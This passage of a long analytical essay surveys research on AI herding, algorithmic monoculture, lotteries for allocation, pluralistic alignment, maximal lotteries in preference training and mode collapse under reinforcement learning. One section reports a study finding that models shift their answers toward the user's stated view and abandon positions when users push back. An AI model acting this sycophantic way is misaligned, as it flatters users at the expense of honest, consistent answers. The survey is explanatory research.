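Copies can also converge because each one sees what earlier copies did. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models using 48 newly written songs. Each agent had its own invented persona and tastes, picked four songs from a list of titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw how many recommendations each song already had, and half of those groups also saw the list sorted by popularity.

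When agents saw the counts, every model's recommendations moved away from those its agents made independently. With the songs in random order, the KL divergence between the two was on average about nine times as large as in a well-known human experiment, and with the songs in order of popularity it was four times as large. For all 13 models, when the lists were ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward the songs' independent appeal. The language models showed no such tendency on average when the lists were ordered.

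The comparison is rough because the human subjects listened to different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. According to the survey, nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets.

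Hiding the counts seems a more obvious remedy for the song recommendations than randomizing. The agents already had varied tastes and sampled randomly, and they spread out well when they couldn't see the counts. Hiding the counts would preserve that variety without making any agent recommend a song it liked less.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

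Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whoever hires them. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is divided by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for the firms' own evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

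| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with 1.239, instead of the 1.241 it would have had if neither did. When the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that candidate. Two separate evaluators are less likely to both miss the best candidate, who goes unhired 11.6 percent of the time with separate evaluators and 12.4 percent with the algorithm.

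Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models of error don't. In one, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, with 15 candidates, a firm does better using its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own.

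The calculated losses are small. The loss is about 4 percent in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A large enough gain in accuracy also outweighs the harm. In the example above, sharing the algorithm is better for both firms once its factor exceeds about 2.22. The result shows that individual accuracy isn't a reliable guide to the quality of decisions across a field, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster.

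### Random draws, independent errors and different models

These firms should not randomize. Suppose the first firm has hired the algorithm's top candidate. On average, the second firm's hire is worth 1.00 if it also follows the algorithm, 1.03 if it uses its own, less accurate evaluator, and 0.76 if it tosses a coin between the two remaining candidates. The evaluator helps because it adds information about the candidates, which a coin does not.

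Random draws help when the actions are about equally good and the harm comes from too many agents taking the same one, as with the tasks and the roads. When the agents are trying to find out what is true or who is best, it helps if their errors are independent. Sampling one model many times varies its answers somewhat, but they all share the model's misconceptions about the question.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. If N agents make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of their average error is

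(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term toward zero and leaves the second unchanged. In one experiment, researchers asked seven language models to trade in 64 scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. This residual had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a more extreme estimate, that ten forecasters tuned to human preferences are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If that estimate measures variance in the same way, the formula implies a correlation of nearly 0.7.

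Using different models helps only to the extent that they differ, and buying from several vendors does not guarantee that they will. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, pairs of models from the same company were not significantly more alike than pairs from different companies. More capable models were more alike, whoever made them. Models can also give similar answers to open-ended questions.

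Similar behavior is sometimes useful. In the simulated markets that Ross and colleagues ran, replacing random traders with language models brought prices closer to true values, because the models all bought when an asset was cheap. But when every model read the same false commentary, which claimed that the asset's estimated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Randomizing trades would have reduced both the error and the useful trading. Giving some traders a different news source would have been a more direct remedy.

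### The same people rejected everywhere

Besides harming the overall result, shared models may concentrate their mistakes on the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.1 percent of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual share is 1 percent, the measure is 10.

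Researchers trained models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from separate samples of the same size. When the models shared records, more people were usually failed by every model. The models' overall error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

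Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared foundation failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In tests on text, the result depended on how they adapted the shared model. Failures were more concentrated on individuals than on racial groups, so an audit by race can miss people whom every system rejects. These tests used standard datasets and don't establish how often real employers or lenders turn away the same people.

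Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this pattern systemic exclusion and, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), think it is unfair at scale even if the shared system is highly accurate. *Algorithmic Pluralism* recommends opening more paths to jobs and education, with different tests for different strengths, so that no single algorithm decides so much. Others would use lotteries.

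### Lotteries for scarce goods

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin is better than giving it to one of them, because the coin gives both a chance even though one still goes without. If Diamond is right, the value of a policy depends on the chances it gives people as well as on the outcomes, and the Bayesian proof no longer rules out a strict preference for randomizing.

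The philosopher John Broome developed a similar view. In his account, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it, for instance because of need or merit. If two people have equal claims to a kidney, giving it outright to one overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives each a chance at the kidney as a kind of substitute for it. For unequal claims, Broome favors a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim, because he thinks it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all if equal claims call for equal chances.

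Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply this to algorithms that score applicants. In their simplest lottery, each person's chance of winning the first available place is their score divided by the total of all scores. The winner is then removed, and the draw repeats until no places remain. They give two reasons for preferring this to always taking the top scorers. The lottery gives people with weaker claims a chance, and it reflects the uncertainty in the scores, which always taking the top scorers ignores even when applicants differ by only 0.01.

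The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery can be very unfair. Jain, Creel and Wilson adapt his objection to two patients competing for a kidney, one with a 99 percent chance of surviving after the transplant and the other with a 1 percent chance. If the second patient wins the lottery, the first has a serious complaint. They therefore suggest a partial lottery. With 100 places for 400 applicants, for example, the top 50 get places outright, the next 100 enter a weighted lottery for the other 50, and the rest get nothing.

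In a simulation with those proportions, the partial lottery lowered the average quality of those selected by about 2 percent. When there were more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by more than 20 percent. In a test on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to find people who would stay out of work for at least a year, a similar lottery made the selections 0.8 percent worse.

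They also retrained a model 11 times on random halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got help, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had ranked them there. With one type of model, this randomized nearly a third of the places and lowered the success rate only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. The versions' rankings differ most for people whose scores are least certain, so the lottery mainly affects them.

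Jain, Creel and Wilson would not use lotteries everywhere. A criminal court has to judge each defendant on the evidence, and defendants are not competing for a limited supply of acquittals. They also do not think the inconsistency of human judges is a good substitute for a lottery, since bias can concentrate human errors on the same groups. Each decision-maker also needs to run its own lottery, because if every employer used the results of one lottery, the losers would be rejected everywhere, as they are under a shared ranking.

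### A defense of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to these worries in turn in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Raghavan also coauthored the two-firm hiring model. They mostly discuss an extreme case in which every firm hires from one ranking, and compare it with polyculture, in which each firm has its own ranking.

One reply to the objection that a shared ranking excludes people is that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms rank applicants. If the top candidate takes a job at one firm, the next firm hires the runner-up. This is correct for jobs, but not for things one person can get several of, such as interviews. Suppose five firms each interview 10 of 100 applicants. With a shared ranking, the same 10 people get all the interviews and 90 get none. If each firm draws its 10 at random, about 59 get none. But if each firm hires 10 people and nobody can hold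 two jobs, 50 people get jobs under either system.

Hedden and Raghavan think an interview usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job. They acknowledge that monoculture would probably exclude more people where one person can win repeatedly, as with film awards. A thousand copies of an AI model can likewise all recommend the same restaurant, so Hedden and Raghavan's reply is weaker for recommendations than for jobs.

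Critics also fear that a single biased algorithm could shut out a whole social group, which seems less likely if 90 firms each use a different one. Hedden and Raghavan answer that under polyculture a group can miss out even if no algorithm ranks it last. If every firm ranks the same person second and a different person first, the person ranked second never gets an offer. When nothing is known about the algorithms' biases, a group is equally likely to be excluded under either system. Monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is severely biased against some group, and safer if none is.

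Broome's argument is about chances rather than outcomes, and it has drawn three replies. First, a shared algorithm can include a lottery, and a set of different algorithms can be entirely deterministic. Second, fairness may require giving a job to the person with the strongest claim, and Broome offers little argument against this beyond finding it implausible. Third, even if fair chances would be 90 and 10 percent, giving the job outright to the stronger candidate is closer to those chances than a 50/50 lottery is. The third reply is a good warning against adding randomness for its own sake, but it doesn't count against a lottery whose odds match the strength of the candidates' claims.

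A shared ranking might leave the same people jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan respond that any decent algorithm accounts for new qualifications and recent work, and that varied, accurate algorithms might also keep rejecting the same people. They find that concerns about agency count both for and against using a single algorithm. One algorithm gives applicants a single target to game, but a market with many different tests favors people with the time and money to prepare for all of them.

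They take the loss of information more seriously. When many firms make independent errors, the market as a whole can identify good candidates better than one equally accurate algorithm can. They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that averages all the firms' evaluations. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Firms that expect to profit from new information also have a reason to stop relying on the shared ranking.

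The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that it explores too little. Suppose people choose between two options of unknown quality, and each person picks whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never learn of the mistake. Under polyculture, separate groups keep their own records, so they are less likely to all make this error. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, polyculture identifies the better option more often. Platforms can reduce the problem by showing some less proven options.

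In a hiring version of this simulation, an ensemble that began with everyone's information made better choices overall than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. Building it could be impractical, because someone would have to collect every firm's evaluations and keep paying for them. An ensemble also improves only the accuracy of the shared advice, so 50 drivers who all follow the same recommendation still end up on the same road.

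## Sampling answers to reflect many views

The argument for giving people different answers to a political question is that they disagree about it, and a model that always picks one side misrepresents them. On this view, the model should give each answer about as often as people would. This differs from the reason to vary drivers' routes, because people who read the same answer don't get in each other's way as drivers on the same road do.

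### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to represent disagreement.

- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer at once. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
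- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply three kinds of pluralistic model to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical city, 50 percent of people want a broad expansion, 30 percent want one with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change. An Overton-pluralistic model explains all three positions to everyone who asks. A steerable model that is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility answers accordingly. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each person one position, drawn with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

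Only distributional pluralism calls for randomness. Varied answers aren't enough, because some of them may be views that nobody holds. If nearly everyone in a city agreed, a model that nearly always gave the same answer would represent them accurately.

### The case for sampling in proportion

If a million residents ask and the model always recommends a broad expansion, it never offers anyone the views held by the other half of the city. Sampling in proportion to each view's support would offer the exemptions to about 300,000 people and the status quo to about 200,000. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity because diversity is a desirable feature of societies. Broome's argument for weighted lotteries also supports proportional sampling, if a view's share of the population gives it a claim to be heard.

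But sampling in proportion makes people less likely to get the answer they agree with.

| Policy | Chance that people see their own view: broad expansion | Exemptions | No change | Average over all residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommend broad expansion | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Sample in proportion | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| Present all three views | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The drop from 50 to 38 percent has the same cause as the drop from 70 to 58 percent for someone who guesses quiz answers in proportion to their confidence, which is that sampling sometimes picks an answer other than the most probable one. So sampling has to be justified by fairness between views, or by the value of encountering views one doesn't hold.

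The case for sampling is stronger when the model represents a population. Researchers use language models to test survey questions and to simulate groups of people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from the Pew Research Center's surveys, in which 53.8 percent of respondents called more federal spending on education a top priority and 34 percent called it important but not a top priority. If 1,000 simulated respondents all gave the most likely answer, a researcher would conclude that everyone considered it a top priority.

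A simulation doesn't always need random draws. A program could assign the first answer to exactly 538 of the 1,000 respondents, which would match the survey more closely than independent draws do. It could also give each respondent a different background and use a deterministic model to generate each answer. Random draws are useful when nobody can coordinate the respondents or describe them in enough detail to explain why their answers differ.

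Creative requests need varied answers too. A 2024 paper by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which Jo cites, found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their work less diverse as a whole. A writer who asks an AI for a plot may be delighted with the best one, but much less so after learning that thousands of other writers got the same plot.

### Facts, values, taste and invention

Whether a model should sample its answers depends on the kind of question. On factual questions, it should give everyone the best-supported answer and say how sure it is. If a quarter of a population believes that antibiotics cure colds, a model that samples answers by popularity would tell a quarter of its users that they do. Sampling by the model's own confidence has the same fault on a smaller scale, since it gives some users an answer that the model rates as less likely to be true.

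Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. The second test is risky for factual questions, because large majorities have often been wrong. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The second test here has a similar weakness, since it would count the false belief about antibiotics as reasonable.

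Many questions mix facts and values. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, point out that attitudes to vaccination vary with trust in institutions, religious belief and personal experience even where the medical evidence is clear. A model should give everyone who asks the same account of what a vaccine does, but it can reasonably present several views on whether a government should require vaccination.

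Evidence can't settle a question that is purely about values, so a sampled answer needn't be false. It is still one-sided, and the person who gets it may not realize that the model gave someone else the opposite advice. Sampling is easier to justify on questions of taste. Someone who asks what to cook tonight loses little if the model picks at random from a list of good dishes, and gets some variety by asking again tomorrow. But a model with information about their tastes can do better than a random pick.

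For open-ended creative tasks, however, matching how often people give each answer may be a poor goal. If people were asked to name the hero of a story, many would choose the same few names, and an agent that sampled in proportion would reproduce those clichés. A better method is to set a standard of quality and choose with equal probability among all the options that meet it, much as a quantilizer samples from the actions that score well enough.

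### One draw or the whole distribution

A model can also tell everyone that about half of residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 20 percent want no change. This needs no randomness and informs each person better than a single sampled recommendation does. It is also consistent, whereas a model that sampled recommendations in proportion to these shares would give someone who asked twice two different recommendations 62 percent of the time.

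For contested questions in conversation, I think of no advantage of the draw that would outweigh this.

 

Sometimes an agent can't give the whole distribution of views. An agent that redesigns a street has to choose one layout, and a simulated voter has to cast one vote. A full answer can also mislead if it presents a fringe view and a well-supported one as equals. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, although they note that language models found this difficult in 2024. Publishing each view's share could also draw people toward the majority, as the song counts did with AI agents. And a model that can state the right shares often can't sample from them, so a developer who needs samples can't assume that a model will draw them correctly because it describes the distribution well.

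Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that people never see a model's distribution of answers. Each person gets one reply, and models tend to shift that reply toward the view the person has expressed. If every resident states an opinion about car-free streets and the model agrees with each of them, its pooled answers match the city's views perfectly, at 50, 30 and 20 percent, but nobody has heard a view other than their own.

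A developer could catch this by checking the model's answers separately for people who state different views. Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and argue that a model should say when its view is one of several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only when it gets a good reason. In a small test, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to move toward the user's view and scored poorly on revising their position for good reasons. Random sampling would not help with any of this, since a model can draw its first answer at random and still abandon it as soon as the user complains.

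### Whose views count

A target distribution has to reflect the views of some population, and choosing that population is a value judgment. Suppose 80 percent of people in a country of 9 million favor a policy, and 20 percent do in a neighboring country of 1 million. Combined support is 74 percent if each person counts equally and 50 percent if each country does. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) lists other possible populations, including local communities, experts in the field and historically marginalized groups.

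A developer who uses a deterministic policy to give the majority's answer must still choose which population to count. Sampling makes that choice more visible because it requires the exact share of the population that holds each view. Developers can disclose which population they used or, as Ratto and colleagues suggest, let users select one.

Even with the right population, a model can match the overall split of answers and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80 percent prefer option A and one in which 20 percent do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gives A half the time overall, so its total variation distance from the whole population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. A researcher who used it to study either group would mistake the minority view for the majority view.

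Populations also hold harmful and mistaken views, and sampling answers in proportion to their popularity repeats the common ones most often. Ratto and colleagues add that surveys reflect existing inequalities, so copying their results can preserve old exclusions. A historian or pollster needs the model to reproduce those views anyway. For someone seeking advice, Sorensen and colleagues suggest sampling only reasonable answers. If three answers were held by 50, 30 and 20 percent of people and a developer ruled out the least popular, the model would give the other two 62.5 and 37.5 percent of the time. Those rates would no longer match the population, and the developer would have to defend the decision about what is reasonable.

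### When majorities go in a circle

A different argument for randomizing comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences into decisions. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three people and three colors, in which each person could also stand for a third of a large population.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
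|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Red | Blue | Green |
| Bob | Green | Red | Blue |
| Carla | Blue | Green | Red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Whichever color a model always gives, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

A model that picks each color with probability 1/3 ties, on average, with a model that always answers red. A third of the time both answer red. A third of the time the first model answers blue, which loses to red by two to one, and a third of the time it answers green, which beats red by two to one. The same is true against a model that always answers blue or always answers green, so no fixed answer beats choosing uniformly at random.

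A maximal lottery generalizes this to any set of preferences. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer answer a to answer b, minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery π is maximal if

Σ π(a) M(a, b) π′(b) ≥ 0, summed over all a and b,

for every other lottery π′. This describes an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game in which two players each pick an answer and the winner's payoff is the size of its majority. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists.

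An answer that beats every other in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the maximal lottery gives such an answer all the probability. Suppose 40 percent of a city wants a broad expansion of car-free streets, 35 percent wants exemptions and 25 percent wants no change, and the first and last groups both rank exemptions second. Exemptions beat broad expansion by 60 to 40 and no change by 75 to 25. The maximal lottery therefore recommends exemptions to everyone, while sampling answers in proportion to their support recommends them to only 35 percent of people.

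The two arguments for randomizing thus support different policies. Voting theorists call sampling in proportion to first choices "random dictatorship", because it is equivalent to picking one person at random and giving their favorite answer. Its advantage is that people have no reason to lie about their favorite, since their response matters only if they are picked.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency conditions. First, if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it too. Second, adding variants of one answer should not change the probability of another answer. No rule without randomness meets both conditions, and random dictatorship meets only the first. The original proof treated the electorate as a set of fractions, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice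 Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended it to finite numbers of voters.

The lottery doesn't remove the complaint that motivated it. Once it draws red, Bob and Carla still prefer green and would like another draw, as Zollman would predict. Real elections also rarely produce cycles, so a maximal lottery will often be deterministic.

Offering several answers can work better than drawing one at random. In the color example, a model that offers any two colors and lets each person choose beats the third by two to one, without any randomness. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a policy offering k answers can reach a win rate of k/(k + 1), while the policy that matches a maximal lottery wins half the time against any other policy. Drawing repeatedly from a maximal lottery can still produce only one answer. If one answer beats every rival by 51 to 49, every draw gives that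 answer, and the other 49 percent never see an alternative.

### Lotteries in preference training

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Maura-Rivero and colleagues build on an earlier proof that the standard scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer.

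The Borda count can pick one answer even when most people prefer another. Suppose two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three people rank blue first, red second and green third. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue wins by 3 points to 2.

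Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a game. Two policies each produce an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. They also trained copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons of the three colors. With the five voters above, RLHF produced red and the lottery method produced blue. With the three-way cycle, RLHF produced green every time, a color determined by chance during training, while the lottery method produced each color about 33 percent of the time. Training can therefore produce an intended mixture of three one-word answers, a far simpler task than matching views expressed in whole paragraphs.

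Maximal lotteries can also respond strangely when opinions change. In this example, 15 percent of people come to prefer red to blue and nobody else changes their mind.

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | 35% | 35% |
| Green, red, blue | 20% | 35% |
| Blue, green, red | 30% | 30% |
| Green, blue, red | 15% | 0% |

Before the change, the maximal lottery gives red and blue 43 percent each and green 14 percent. Afterwards, it gives red and blue 30 percent each and green 40 percent, so red is less likely to be chosen even though it has become more popular. Similarly, in matching pennies, raising one player's payoff from an action changes the other player's odds. Here both players use the same lottery, so when red beats blue by a larger margin, the lottery gives more weight to green, which beats red.

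Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove that Nash learning can fail in this way exactly when its KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the model's starting probabilities, is below a certain bound. A stronger penalty prevents the failure but keeps the model closer to those probabilities. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate scoring model, never fails in this way. They also prove that the result of Nash learning can depend on the order in which developers apply two batches of feedback.

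A majority preference can also hide poor results for a minority. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) use lotteries to choose among models instead of answers, and find that maximal lotteries can favor models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. They propose instead choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result across plausible changes in the preference data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a training method that aligns a model with groups in proportion to their shares of the population.

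### Matching real populations

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to make the distribution of a model's answers match a population's. By October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani had mapped 29 papers that pursued some form of pluralism and tested it against a defined group of people. Most of these papers concerned steering a model toward particular views or matching the share of people who give each answer. Only five tested whether a model matched those shares within subgroups.

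*Demographic Pluralism* tries to match national opinion without training on any survey answers. For a given question and country, the method always uses age and gender, and a language model adds other characteristics relevant to the question, such as religion or education. Software combines public statistics on these characteristics into demographic groups, and a model writes several perspectives for each group. A model then estimates how someone with each perspective would answer, and the software averages the estimates.

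Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,088 questions and 131 countries from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results. They measured error by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero when the two are identical. They mainly compared their method with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the answers of models trained on text from different communities.

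| Model | Asked directly | Modular Pluralism | Demographic Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 |

The improvement is consistent, but the remaining error is large. With base-2 logarithms, a distance of 0.27 is the gap between a 50/50 split and an 80/20 split. The figures in the last column come from weighting every demographic group equally. This matched the population slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated sizes, because the method made larger errors on larger groups.

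Training on real survey answers gave results that varied more between models. On questions held back from training, an earlier method of this kind reached a distance of 0.217 with Mistral-7B, the best result for that model, but 0.539 with Qwen2.5-7B. Demographic Pluralism stayed between 0.270 and 0.292 across all four models.

Jo trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on American opinion surveys. The training minimizes −Σ P log Q, where P is the share of people who gave each answer and Q is the model's probability for it. This sum is smallest when Q equals P, so training pushes the model toward the survey shares. Rewarding only the most popular answer would instead push that answer's probability toward 100 percent.

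Jo measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move along an ordered scale to turn one distribution into the other. Training cut the average error from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Using the single best temperature for all questions lowered it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question lowered it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the survey results in advance.

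Training on one topic also improved the match on nearly every other topic, with the largest gains between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. But the model did worse on a general knowledge test after training.

Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books. The total variation distance on new questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. This copy did better on the knowledge test, but it left about one story in three unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. Both studies used small models, so larger ones may do better. Still, a developer who trains a model to match a population should test its other abilities afterwards.

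### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. The February 2025 version includes the headings "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum," as listed in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The second heading fits steerable pluralism well. Both are user-level rules, and the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that users or developers can override user-level defaults.

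Anthropic has trained its Claude models since early 2024 to discuss politics "as objectively and fairly as possible," according to its page on even-handedness. The models are also meant to avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's standing instructions were not to volunteer political opinions, and to be able to state opposing views well enough that the people who hold them would accept its account, a standard called the "Ideological Turing Test."

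None of these instructions calls for picking a side at random. Anthropic's constitution also describes an exercise of imagining that 1,000 users sent the same message, which favors a balanced reply on contested questions. If 1,000 residents asked about car-free streets, sampling in proportion would send about 500 of them an argument for broad expansion, 300 an argument for exemptions and 200 an argument for no change. A balanced reply would give all 1,000 residents all three arguments, and anyone could check its fairness by reading one copy.

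## Why training pushes models toward a single answer

The usual training methods tend to produce mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though others are as good. A developer who wants varied answers, for a simulated survey or for an inspector that chooses at random, has to work against these methods.

Part of the explanation is the Bayesian proof again. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn the highest average reward, and no mixture of answers earns more on average than the best answer alone. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that training a language model on reward alone therefore makes its distribution collapse. Robert Kirk and colleagues later found that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) recount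 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Models also lose variety among equally good answers, for reasons that depend on how training proceeds. The proof doesn't cover this loss, since every mixture of those answers earns the same reward.

### A head start is enough

Suppose a model gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ, which it converts to a probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σ exp(zₖ). Let rᵢ be the answer's reward and r̄ the model's average reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that if training follows the slope of the average reward, each score changes at the rate

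dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

The part in brackets is how much better the answer is than average. The factor pᵢ appears because the model learns only from answers it produces, so of two equally good answers, the more common one gets the bigger push.

A model chooses among three answers with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so the first answer's score, z₁, initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10 and the second's, z₂, at 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06. Throughout training, the ratio of these two rates is p₁/p₂ = exp(z₁)/exp(z₂), so exp(−z₁) − exp(−z₂) stays constant.

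The wrong answer's score falls without limit, and because the changes to the three scores always add up to zero, z₁ + z₂ rises without limit. If the scores start at the logarithms of the probabilities, exp(−z₂) starts at 3.33 and exp(−z₁) at 2. Their difference is the constant, so it stays at 1.33. This means exp(−z₂) can never fall below 1.33, so z₂ has an upper limit. Only z₁ can keep rising, so the second answer's probability goes to zero.

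| Training time (steps × step size) | First right answer | Second right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 13 | 67% | 29% | 5% |
| 59 | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| 360 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1,375 | 93% | 7% | 0.04% |
| 127,000 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.0004% |

By time 59 the model is right 99 percent of the time, and almost all later change is a slow shift from one right answer to the other. Late in training, the second right answer's probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so each halving takes four times as long as the one before. The push toward a single answer weakens as the wrong answer disappears, so the ratio between the right answers does not grow exponentially. Sinha and colleagues say it does, but that would require a constant push. A developer who stops training early keeps much of the variety.

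They also write that collapse occurs even when all rewards are equal. Under the exact equation it doesn't, because equal rewards make rᵢ − r̄ zero for every answer, so no score changes.

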